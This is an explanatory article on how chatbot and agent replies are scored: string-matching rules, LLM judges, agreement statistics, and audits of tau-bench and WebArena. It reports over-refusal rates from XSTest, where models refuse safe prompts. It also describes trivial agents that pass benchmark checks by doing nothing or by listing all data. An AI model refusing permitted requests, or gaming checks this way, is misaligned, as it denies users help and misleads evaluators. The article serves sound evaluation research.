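# Scoring chatbot and agent replies: string matching, LLM judges and their agreement with human raters

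## Two ways to score a reply, and how a scorer is checked against people

Developers of chatbots and agents need to find out how often the replies are right. Human grading is slow and expensive, so they leave most of it to one of two kinds of program. A string rule compares the reply with a reference answer, a text fixed in advance as correct. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade a reply or to choose between two. A scorer is any procedure that turns a reply into a score, so the term covers both programs and human raters. Companies choose which model to release partly on such scores, so they need to know how closely a scorer's verdicts match those of people. There are several ways to measure this, and the same scorer can look very different depending on which one is used.

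### Four replies to one question

A customer asks a shop's chatbot how long they have to return a pair of shoes. The shop allows 30 days, and the reference answer is "30 days". Here are four possible replies, each with verdicts from the shop's staff and three scorers.

| Reply | Staff | Exact match | Containment match | LLM judge with the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "30 days" | pass | pass | pass | pass |
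| "You have a month" | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| "Not 30 days but 60" | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| "Thanks for getting in touch! You can send the shoes back within 30 days of delivery for a full refund, as long as you have not worn them outside. Please keep the receipt and use the prepaid label in the box." | pass | fail | pass | pass |

Exact match passes a reply only if it equals the reference answer character for character, usually after normalisation such as ignoring capital letters. It therefore fails two replies that would have helped the customer. Containment match passes a reply if the reference answer appears anywhere inside it. It passes the long paragraph that exact match failed, but it also passes "Not 30 days but 60", which contains the same characters. Each rule gets two of the four replies wrong, and neither uses the customer's question.

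In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave each LLM judge the question, the list of reference answers and the reply, and told it to output a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". With a prompt like that, a capable model can connect "a month" with "30 days" and take account of the "not" in the third reply. The last column shows the verdicts of a judge that works properly. Real judges also make mistakes, including some kinds that no string rule makes.

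### What there is to check

The question about returns has one checkable fact for an answer, but many questions do not. If the customer writes that the shoes arrived damaged and asks what to do, good replies may differ in wording, order and the advice itself, and no list of reference answers could cover them all. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, scores answers directly when correctness has a canonical form or a check that a computer can run. When valid replies vary in content and presentation, he uses an LLM judge with a rubric, a written list of criteria. He also wants the normalisation to follow from the task, with no adjustments after seeing the model's mistakes. On that advice, the shop may list "a month" as a second reference answer before the test, but not afterwards to improve a preferred chatbot's score.

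A single test can need both kinds of scorer. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models follow several instructions given over a conversation. Python programs check the 2,132 format constraints, such as using a keyword a set number of times. Another 10,003 items cover requirements such as keeping the persona of a tour guide. Fixed detectors check 2,044 of these, and LLM judges check the other 7,959.

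A judge's task depends heavily on whether it has a reference answer. A judge that sees only the customer's question and the reply "Not 30 days but 60" doesn't know the shop's policy and can at best guess from what shops usually offer. Open-ended replies often have no reference answer, so the score rests on a general impression of quality. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts, using data that already marked one reply to each prompt as better. On a scale of 1 to 10, the better replies nearly always scored high, often above 8, but the worse ones scored only slightly lower, averaging between 7 and 8 with some judges. On a scale of 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the better reply a strictly higher score only 50.1% of the time, and InternLM2.5 20B only 16.9%.

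Those judges worked pointwise, scoring one reply at a time. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two replies to the same question and picks the better one, which reveals differences that are lost when both replies score 8. But the verdict doesn't show whether either reply is good. "Not 30 days but 60" and "90 days" both mislead the customer, yet a pairwise judge still picks a winner unless its prompt allows a tie. Choosing between "30 days" and the long paragraph means weighing brevity against courtesy, and people would disagree about that too.

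### One table of 100 replies

To check a scorer, researchers collect human labels for a sample of replies and run the scorer on the same sample. A human label is the verdict of one rater or the majority verdict of several. Suppose people pass 80 of 100 replies, and the scorer passes 76 of those 80 and 14 of the 20 that people fail.

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer passes | 76 true positives (TP) | 14 false positives (FP) | 90 |
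| Scorer fails | 4 false negatives (FN) | 6 true negatives (TN) | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A false positive is a reply that the scorer passes but people reject, such as "Not 30 days but 60" under containment match. A false negative is a reply that the scorer fails but people accept, such as "You have a month" under either string rule. All the usual measures are calculated from the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

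| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | (TP + TN) / all replies | 82 / 100 = 82% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 76 / 90 = 84% |
| Recall, or true positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 76 / 80 = 95% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 14 / 20 = 70% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 6 / 20 = 30% |
| Cohen's kappa (κ) | (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) | 0.31 |
| Scott's pi (π) | the same, with a different Pₑ | 0.29 |

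The scorer has poor specificity, catching only six of the 20 bad replies, even though its agreement, precision and recall look respectable. A program that passed every reply unread would reach 80% agreement, 80% precision and 100% recall on this sample, so the scorer's 82% agreement is high mainly because most of the replies are good.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement above chance the scorer achieves. It equals (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.82, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if people and the scorer gave their verdicts independently but kept their own pass rates. People pass 80% of the replies and the scorer passes 90%, so by chance both would pass 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% and both would fail 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%. Pₑ is therefore 0.74, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. Kappa is 1 for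 perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, as with the program that passes everything, and negative for agreement below chance.

Scott's pi uses Pₑ = p² + (1 − p)², where p is the average of the two pass rates. Here p is 0.85, Pₑ is 0.745 and pi is about 0.29. Thakur and colleagues prefer pi because kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own pass rate, which partly discounts a difference the comparison should expose (here, that the scorer is more lenient than people). Pi and kappa are equal when both raters pass the same share of replies. An appendix to their paper prints the formula for Cohen's kappa under Scott's name, so anyone copying it should check the chance term first. Krippendorff's alpha is the measure to use when there are more than two raters, some ratings are missing, or scores lie on an ordered scale.

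### High agreement with a low kappa

Kappa depends heavily on the mix of good and bad items. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compared tables of 100 items on which two raters answer yes or no. In two of the tables, the raters agree on 85 items. Kappa is 0.70 in the table where both raters split the items almost evenly, but 0.32 in the table where one rater says yes to 85 items and the other to 90. In a third table, the raters agree on 90 items, all of them yes, and kappa is −0.05. In the calculations in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, this effect became evident once one class made up more than 60% of the items.

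A low kappa can therefore come from a lopsided sample as well as from a poor scorer. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), three annotators compared pairs of texts. On one group of pairs, their raw agreement was 97.6%, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was only 0.324 because almost every label was "same". The researchers based their quality threshold on raw agreement because a kappa threshold would have excluded their cleanest data.

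For the 100 replies, by contrast, a balanced sample does not make the scorer look better. If it kept its 95% recall and 70% false positive rate on 50 good replies and 50 bad ones, agreement would drop to 62.5% and kappa to 0.25. The scorer accepts most bad replies, which is hard to see in a sample with few of them. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which LLMs checked the sentence pairs of a grammar benchmark. The LLMs agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But human verdicts cast doubt on 5.5% of the pairs, while a panel of LLMs flagged only 1.7%.

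Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object to every measure that changes with the proportion of good and bad replies, including kappa. They recommend the mean of recall and specificity, called balanced accuracy. It is 62.5% for the scorer of the 100 replies and 50% for a program that passes every reply. In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 replies break a rule. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless replies, while judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. Judge B has the higher percent agreement (90% to 85%), but judge A has the higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge for ranking models in 75.2% of those choices, against 67.5% for percent agreement.

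Agreement figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compare 85% agreement with a kappa of about 0.48 on MT-Bench, a 2023 set of 80 two-turn questions with human votes on pairs of chatbot replies. They call percent agreement "exact match", which is unrelated to the string-matching rule of that name. Their agreement figure also excludes pairs that people rated as ties, so kappa's correction for chance explains only part of the gap.

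Collot and colleagues also object that kappa measures consistency between two raters, when the goal is accuracy against the truth. This is fair as long as the human labels are correct.

### Errors in the human labels

Raters come close to full agreement when a question has one short answer and the instructions settle the awkward cases. Thakur and colleagues had three people grade 1,200 answers to trivia questions, and on average a rater agreed with the majority on 98.5% of them, though this figure is slightly raised because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. Their guidelines told raters to pass a correct answer wrapped in needless words, which covers the shop's long paragraph, and to fail an answer that wasn't specific enough, such as "December" for "December 20". "You have a month" falls between the two. The shop's staff passed it, but a strict rater could object that a month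 from 1 February is usually 28 days.

People agree less when the questions are looser. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers graded open-ended answers to Brazilian university entrance questions and gave the same verdict on 94.5% of 200 rubric items, with a kappa of 0.82. The researchers treat this level of agreement as the practical ceiling for a judge. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts sorted chatbots' replies to users who disagreed with them, and their kappa on one of the main categories was only 0.54. An LLM judge reached 0.52 against one of the experts. Since the experts agreed with each other only slightly more than that, much of the difficulty lies in the categories rather than the judge. In the conversation data of *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

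Wrong labels can make a scorer look worse or better than it is. If raters mislabel 5 of 100 replies, a flawless scorer agrees with them on 95, while a scorer that makes the same 5 mistakes and no others agrees on all 100.

Agreement also depends on who the raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. One LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers', where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the rest of the group, so they were not answering at random. They seem to have rated something else, and the experts' scores predicted theirs no better than the judge's did. Raters can therefore be consistent without measuring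 what the researcher wants to measure. It is unclear why the two groups diverged, though only the experts had a second round in which they could see one another's first scores.

A judge's agreement with the same group of experts can depend on what counts as a match. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) mentions a judge whose agreement was 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert and 0.51 when it had to match the majority.

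### Scoring replies and ranking systems

Often the shop only needs to know which of several chatbots to use, and a scorer that misjudges many single replies may still rank the chatbots correctly. Rank correlation measures how well two rankings match. With n chatbots and no ties, Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a chatbot's two ranks. Kendall's τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2), where C is the number of pairs of chatbots that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Both measures run from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

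A short calculation by Collot and colleagues shows how the order can survive. If a share x of a system's replies is good, the scorer's pass rate for that system will be TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x). The measured gap between two systems is then (TPR − FPR) times the true gap. For the scorer of the 100 replies the multiplier is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. Chatbots that are right 80% and 60% of the time come out at 90% and 85%. Both scores are too high and the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 5, which takes more replies to tell apart from sampling noise, but the better chatbot still leads. (The same formula, run backwards, can correct a pass rate.)

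All this assumes that the scorer has the same error rates for every system. Suppose that a third chatbot is right 70% of the time but words its wrong replies so smoothly that the scorer passes 90% of them. Its measured pass rate is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 93.5%, and it overtakes the chatbot that is right 80% of the time. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) criticise the usual tests of judges for ignoring which system wrote each reply, and so overlooking factors that affect the ranking. Equal error rates are not always enough. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that a judge that behaves the same way for every system allows a correct ranking from two-level scores, such as pass and fail, but does not guarantee one from scores with three or more levels.

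The ranking of models sometimes holds up very well even when scorers disagree on individual replies. Thakur and colleagues found that containment match had a Scott's pi of only 0.64 with human graders, yet ranked nine models almost exactly as people did (Spearman 0.99). It was too strict with every model, giving the best one 70% where people gave it 91.5%. Xu and colleagues compared three LLM judges. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 94% to 96% of items, but about 90% of items pass under any judge, so much of that agreement is expected by chance, and kappa was only 0.53 to 0.64. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average but barely changed the ranking of the 14 models (Spearman at least 0.97). The comparison had no human labels, so it could not show whether all three judges made the same mistakes.

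In other studies, LLM judges ranked systems differently from people. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports an experiment on search engines in which LLM judges placed every LLM-based ranker above the "oracle" rankers that human judgments had put first. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges re-judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous replies. Kappa with the users' votes was low for every judge, from 0.05 to 0.30. Kendall's tau with the users' ranking of nine systems ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so the best judges put two pairs in a different order from the users' and the worst put 15. Han and Kim had preregistered a prediction that the median tau would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67. A modest difference in kappa could accompany a large difference in tau. Claude Haiku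 4.5 had a kappa of 0.27 and a tau of 0.89, while Claude Opus 5.5 had a kappa of 0.20 and a tau of 0.67.

That study compares each judge's verdict with a single vote by a single user, which reflects taste more than correctness, and GPT-6 Luna, the judge with the lowest agreement, ran with its reasoning turned off. Still, Han and Kim's data distinguish random error from systematic bias. Users had a clear favourite in 23 pairs of systems. The two best judges identified it in 22 of those pairs with 25 verdicts per pair, while the users' own votes needed a sample of 50 or more in eight pairs. GPT-6 Luna could not reliably identify the favourite in 16 of the 23 pairs at any sample size up to 100. Collecting more verdicts averages out random mistakes but does not correct a judge's bias towards the wrong system.

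## Exact match, containment and keyword rules

A string rule gives the same reply the same verdict every time, so all its errors are systematic and collecting more verdicts cannot average them out. Most of these errors are easy to predict from how the rule works.

### From reply to verdict

The program extracts the answer from the reply, normalises it, compares it with each reference answer, and returns pass or fail.

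```
function score(reply, references, rule):
    answer = extract(reply)          # e.g. the text after "Answer:"
    if there is no answer: return FAIL
    a = normalise(answer)
    for each reference in references:
        r = normalise(reference)
        if rule is EXACT and a equals r: return PASS
        if rule is CONTAINMENT and a contains r as whole words: return PASS
    return FAIL

function normalise(text):
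    change to lower case; simplify accents and curly quotes
    remove Markdown marks, and punctuation at either end
    delete "a", "an" and "the"
    write numbers and dates in one form    # "thirty" becomes "30"
    reduce runs of spaces to one space
```

Extraction usually relies on a marker that the model is prompted to use. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that have a forecasting model end with an answer of a few words between tags. The shop from the returns example gave its chatbot no such instruction, so the program takes the whole reply as the answer.

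| Reply after normalisation | Exact match with "30 days" | Containment match |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | pass | pass |
| you have month | fail | fail |
| not 30 days but 60 | fail | pass |
| thanks for getting in touch! you can send shoes back within 30 days of delivery … | fail | pass |

Normalisation is meant to remove differences that don't affect the meaning. "Thirty days." would pass exact match here because the program turns it into "30 days". *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, has a number rule that can parse "57.7 million", "13th" and "thirteen", and requires exact equality unless the task allows a tolerance. But no safe general rule turns "a month" into "30 days", so the shop would have to list that answer separately.

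Normalisation can also remove a difference that matters. Deleting articles turns "vitamin A" into "vitamin", and stripping punctuation from the ends turns "-5" into "5". The date 01/02/2026 means 1 February in Britain and 2 January in the United States. Normalising each answer according to its type is therefore safer. *WebArena-Verified*, the software company ServiceNow's repaired version of a web-agent benchmark, includes a task to report the number of orders in each month from January to May. One agent's answer mixes "Jan" and "Feb" with "March" and "April". The scoring program converts every month to its full name in lower case before comparing. It also prints the raw and converted values side by side so that developers can spot bad conversions.

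Containment match needs a definition of "contains", because a plain character search would find "30 days" inside "130 days". *TimeWarp* prevents this by matching only at word boundaries, so "10" does not match inside "100". Word boundaries do not prevent a false match in "Not 30 days but 60", which contains the whole phrase "30 days" but rejects it as the answer.

### Repeatable, cheap and open to inspection

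Anyone with the reply, the reference answers and the code can reproduce the verdict, because it depends on nothing else. ServiceNow stores each result with checksums, which are short codes that change if anyone edits the tasks or the scoring program. Developers can also rescore old runs without restarting the websites.

A string comparison takes almost no compute, while an LLM judge needs at least one model call per reply. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on an agent that operates computers, used five judge verdicts for each answer on one benchmark.

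On short factual answers, carefully written rules can give nearly the same verdicts as an LLM judge. The rules in *TimeWarp* cover 229 of its 231 goals. When its developers scored runs with both the rules and a GPT-5.1 judge, the two agreed 99.87% of the time. The comparison used no human labels, and the developers don't report the pass rate needed to correct for chance agreement.

The rules can also be checked by reading the code, but reviewers can still miss mistakes. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, describe an example from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. One task asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of characters. The scoring script searches the list for the drug name "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instructions fails. Human reviewers missed the mistake in several rounds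 of review, although it is visible in a single line of code. Tu and colleagues found it by giving LLMs the instructions, reference solution, scoring script and environment settings together. The benchmark's creators confirmed this defect and 11 others.

### Correct replies that fail

Paraphrases, extra words and different forms of a name can all make a correct reply fail. Sarfati and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "the FBI" or "F.B.I." when the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". Normalisation can make the two short forms identical by removing the article and the full stops, but only a list of aliases can connect them to the full name.

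Lists of accepted answers are rarely complete. The trivia questions that Thakur and colleagues used came with such lists, and containment match was still too strict with every model.

A scoring program can fail to extract the answer from a reply before it compares anything. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that some scoring programs for MATH, a dataset of mathematics problems, assume that the answer follows the word "Answer:". A correct reply that says "so x is 12" may therefore be marked wrong. The paper cites an earlier analysis by Hynek Kydlíček and Greg Gandenberger, who found that unstated assumptions about answer format lowered measured performance by 5.3%.

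These may not all be scoring errors. Zhu and colleagues count a reply as a true failure if the task specified a format and the agent ignored it, which is reasonable when another program has to read the answer. But the score then measures both finding the answer and following the format, and a drop in the score doesn't show which one caused it.

Stating the answer format in the prompt reduces false negatives. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of tedious web tasks, added instructions such as "Provide only the answer without any additional words" to tasks scored by exact match. For the shop, such an instruction would change what is being tested. If the chatbot answers "30 days" in the test but writes a paragraph to customers, the test doesn't cover the replies customers receive.

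### Wrong replies that pass

Exact match rarely passes a wrong reply unless the reference answer is wrong, because it allows no other text. Containment match ignores the text around the match. If the reference is "30 days", it passes a negation ("Not 30 days but 60"), a hedge ("It might be 30 days, but I really don't know") and a list of every option ("14 days, 30 days, 60 days or 90 days"). A short reference answer can also match by chance. For example, if the reference is "4", any reply that mentions 4 of something passes.

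The obvious fixes introduce new errors. If the shop fails every reply with "not" before the matched text, it catches "Not 30 days but 60" but also fails "You will not pay a fee if you return them within 30 days". *TimeWarp* has a rule type for strings that must not appear in the answer. The shop could use such a rule to ban "60 days" and "90 days", which would catch the list of options. But it would miss any wrong answer that nobody had thought to ban, and it would fail a correct reply that mentioned 60 days for some other reason. Longer reference answers are less likely to match by chance, but they also miss more paraphrases.

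### Phrases that signal a refusal

Some keyword rules use no reference answer. For example, testers have searched replies for stock phrases to count how often a chatbot refuses to help. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues compared this method with hand labels in *XSTest* (2023). They wrote 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill a Python process", and 200 unsafe ones. Their rule counted a reply as a refusal if it began with "I'm sorry", "as an AI", "I cannot" or a variation. They also had GPT-4 sort the replies into full refusals, partial refusals and full compliance. Three of the researchers labelled all the replies by hand and agreed on 93.8% to 98.4% of them, depending on the model.

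The table gives the percentage of replies that each method counted as refusals, with full and partial refusals added together.

| Model | Safe prompts: hand labels | Phrase rule | GPT-4 | Unsafe prompts: hand labels | Phrase rule | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with system prompt | 59.6 | 48.4 | 36.0 | 100 | 98 | 85 |
| Llama 2 without it | 29.6 | 26.8 | 16.0 | 100 | 95.5 | 73 |
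| Mistral with safety prompt | 18.8 | 15.2 | 9.6 | 96.5 | 67 | 68.5 |
| Mistral without it | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 36 | 7.5 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4 | 8.4 | 13.2 | 6.4 | 99.5 | 96 | 88 |

The phrase rule overcounted some refusals and missed others. On the safe prompts, it counted 33 refusals by GPT-4 where people counted 21, so at least 12 were false alarms. One was a reply about disposing of a dead hamster that began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". On the unsafe prompts, people found 72 refusals by Mistral without a safety prompt, and the rule found 15. GPT-4 used nearly the same sentence for all its full refusals, while the other models worded theirs in many ways.

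The phrase rule came closer than GPT-4 to the hand-labelled refusal rate in seven of the ten comparisons. GPT-4 often failed to recognise partial refusals, while the phrase rule often counted them as refusals, though it could not tell them from full ones. GPT-4 also declined to classify 11 of Mistral's most harmful replies, so the researchers had to count these as compliance themselves. The phrase rule can match the hand-labelled rate and still misclassify individual replies, because missed refusals and false alarms can cancel out. For example, the rule and the researchers both counted four refusals by Mistral on the safe prompts, but these may not be the same four.

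All three methods ranked the 2023 models in the same order on the safe prompts. On the unsafe prompts, the phrase rule put Mistral with its safety prompt almost 30 points behind Llama 2 and GPT-4. The true gap was about 3 points, and most of the apparent gap came from how Mistral worded its refusals. *XSTest* warns that the phrase list needs adapting by hand to each model, so a list that worked on one chatbot may miss most of another's refusals.

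### Required strings in tau-bench and WebArena

A benchmark can check an agent's actions as well as its text. In tau-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and can change records in a database. The scorer compares the final state of the database with the expected one. For some tasks, it also checks that the agent's messages contain required text, which is a containment match.

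WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a site for software projects. According to Miyai and colleagues, some of its checks compare the final web address or the contents of a page with the expected result, and three others check the agent's written answer. Of these three, `exact_match` and `must_include` are the exact and containment rules, while `fuzzy_match` uses an LLM, rather than string matching, to judge whether the answer means the same as the reference. *Surfer 2* counts 176 `must_include` tasks and 45 `exact_match` tasks, so containment errors can affect many more tasks than exact-match errors can.

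### The 2025 audit

Zhu and colleagues audited ten agent benchmarks and reported that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks, because of trivial reference answers. An agent that outputs all the data it can reach passes 40%, because agents can list every answer. They report these pass rates as the amounts by which tau-bench overestimates performance.

| | Airline tasks | Retail tasks |
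|---|---|---|
| Agent that does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Agent that outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |
| Difference, due to the string check | 2 points | 3.6 points |

The agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks because some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. A good agent looks up the ticket, explains the rule and leaves the database unchanged. Doing nothing also leaves the database unchanged, and these tasks require no text, so the do-nothing agent passes. The agent that outputs everything passes the same tasks, plus a few whose required text is in the data. String matching therefore accounts for only 2 of its 40 points on the airline tasks, but more than a third of its 9.6% on the retail tasks.

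The figures show that a score of 38% on tau-bench's airline tasks is no evidence of skill, and an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the useless agents pass the same tasks every time. The figures don't show how much tau-bench inflates an ordinary agent's score, because an agent that passes an impossible task may have handled it properly. Requiring the agent to say that the change is not allowed would catch the silent agent, but the scorer would then have to recognise refusals from their wording.

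Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena overstates agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. In their introduction they attribute the 5.2% to string matching, but in their detailed findings they attribute it to both string matching and the LLM judge. They don't separate the two, so string matching could account for any amount up to the full figure. Containment match lets an agent pass by copying out the contents of a page, and the judge accepts an empty reply when the reference answer is "N/A". In their only worked example, the judge wrongly passed an agent that gave a 45-minute walk and an 8-minute drive, 53 minutes in total, for a journey with a reference answer of 63 minutes.

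Zhu and colleagues note that their results apply to the versions they audited and that later revisions may score differently. In their checklist, they also ask developers to report how trivial agents score. Developers can easily test any string rule this way by scoring an empty reply and a list of every possible answer, then counting how many tasks each passes.

### Successes that WebArena missed

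Miyai and colleagues looked for errors in the opposite direction and found more. They ran three models on 684 WebArena tasks, leaving out the map site, and reviewed the 229 tasks that all three failed. About 134 of these were faulty, or roughly 20% of the 684. In 75 of them, the task or its reference answer was wrong or ambiguous. One task told the agent to buy the highest-rated product under $20 in a category, but the reference answer was that the site could not sort by rating, so an agent that bought a product with a 100% rating failed.

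The other 59 had evaluation faults. A common one was requiring an exact match on tasks where the agent was never told to return only the answer. The 59 also include cases where the LLM judge rejected an answer over its format, so not all of them are string-matching errors. Miyai and colleagues estimate that the faults together limit scores to about 80%.

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed failed runs by GPT 5.5 on a 165-task version of the benchmark. They tested the model with limits of 15 and 25 steps, each with and without written guidance for the tasks.

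| Setting | Passed by the scorer | Passed after human review | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 9 |
| 15 steps with guidance | 49 | 61 | 12 |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 14 |
| 25 steps with guidance | 51 | 63 | 12 |

The reviewers recovered 47 successes, which raised the success rate in each setting by between 5.45 and 8.49 percentage points. The scorer had missed between 15% and 25% of the successes, depending on the setting. At 15 steps, guidance had appeared to make no difference, but after the review there were three more successes with guidance than without it. At 25 steps, the advantage with guidance shrank from eight tasks to six. Neither corrected difference is statistically significant.

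Strict string rules caused only some of these errors. In other cases, the scorer missed a change that the agent had made to the site, or the agent found the answer but ended its run incorrectly. In one run, the agent worked out a driving time of about 3 hours 24 minutes but tried to submit it in an invalid format.

These findings are compatible with the overestimate in the 2025 audit. Zhu and colleagues looked for undeserved passes, while the other two teams reviewed only failures and so could not have found undeserved passes. None of these studies checked both kinds of error on the same runs, so we can't calculate WebArena's net error from them. Expert reviewers in *AgentRewardBench* (2025) also found that rule-based scores tend to understate web agents' success.

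### Two ways to repair the checks

*Surfer 2* corrects 71 WebArena tasks by hand and replaces the string checks with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. A judge can accept an answer with harmless extra words and reject a wrong answer that happens to contain the right string. But since all five judges are the same model, the vote mainly removes random variation and is unlikely to correct errors that GPT-4.1 consistently makes on certain kinds of answers.

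Miyai and colleagues use an LLM judge more sparingly. In their benchmark, it scores only the 24 of 532 tasks that need a comparison of meaning. They checked its verdicts on three models' answers to these tasks and agreed with 70 of the 72. In the other two, the judge rejected a common short name for a product because the reference gave only the official one, as an exact-match rule would have done.

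In *WebArena Verified*, El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) audited all 812 tasks and removed both containment match and the LLM judge. The agent now fills in a form with fixed fields for the type of task, the outcome and the data it found, and a program compares each field after normalising it by type. A long list of guesses no longer passes just because it contains the answer, and an agent that cannot find something must report this with a specific code. The form also catches agents that reach the right page but never read the data from it, which the original benchmark could pass. False negatives fell by about 11% on the one baseline agent the researchers tested.

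Checking fixed fields works well when a program will use the agent's output. It is less useful for testing what a chatbot writes to customers, because the fields leave out the wording of the reply, including any hedge or misleading remark around the correct answer.

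## Fuzzy matching by edit distance, shared words and embeddings

Fuzzy matching scores a reply by how closely it resembles the reference answer, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, so a reply with slightly different wording still gets partial credit. The program can compare characters, words, or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Developers must choose a threshold to turn the score into a pass or a fail, and for short factual answers there is often no good threshold.

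### Edit distance and token F1

The edit distance between two texts, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives the normalised edit distance, and subtracting that from 1 gives a similarity:

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

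Token F1 counts shared words and ignores their order. Precision (P) is the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference answer, recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If a question has several reference answers, the reply's score is its highest F1 against any of them.

One of the shop chatbot's replies, normalised as before, is the wrong answer "not 30 days but 60". The reference is "30 days". The reply has 18 characters, and deleting "not " and " but 60" takes 11 edits, so the similarity is 1 − 11/18 = 0.39. Two of the reply's five words are in the reference, so precision is 0.4. The reply contains both reference words, so recall is 1. F1 is therefore 2 × 0.4 × 1 / 1.4 = 0.57.

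The correct reply "you have month" has 14 characters. Only a space and the "a" in "have" can stay, so the edit distance is 12 and the similarity is 1 − 12/14 = 0.14. The reply shares no words with the reference, so its F1 is 0.

| Reply | Staff | Edit similarity | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30 days" | pass | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "You have a month" | pass | 0.14 | 0 |
| "Not 30 days but 60" | fail | 0.39 | 0.57 |
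| The long paragraph | pass | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The only wrong reply has the second-highest score on both measures. The long paragraph scores badly because both measures penalise every extra word, however polite or useful.

### BLEU and ROUGE

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, starts with Pₙ, the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference, where each n-gram in the reference can be matched only once. It then takes the geometric mean over several lengths, usually one to four words:

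BLEU = b × (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(1/N)

The factor b penalizes short replies. It equals 1 if the reply is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the number of words in the reference and c is the number in the reply.

ROUGE comes from research on summarization. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the reply. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the number of words in the reply gives precision, and dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives recall. Researchers usually report the F1 of the two.

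For "not 30 days but 60", P₁ is 2/5 and P₂ is 1/4, so BLEU with N = 2 (BLEU-2) is √(0.4 × 0.25) = 0.32. ROUGE-L is 0.57, the same as token F1, because the shared words are in the same order. BLEU-4 is 0 because the reference, "30 days", has only two words, so no run of three can match. BLEU-4 therefore makes little sense for such short answers.

BLEU works much better in translation, where the source text determines most of what the output should contain. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compared several measures with human ratings of translation systems from a 2018 evaluation. BLEU's correlation with the human ratings was at least 0.97 for six of the seven languages translated into English, and 0.66 for the seventh, Turkish. These correlations are based on each system's average score, so errors on single sentences could cancel out.

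### Why a pass threshold is unsafe

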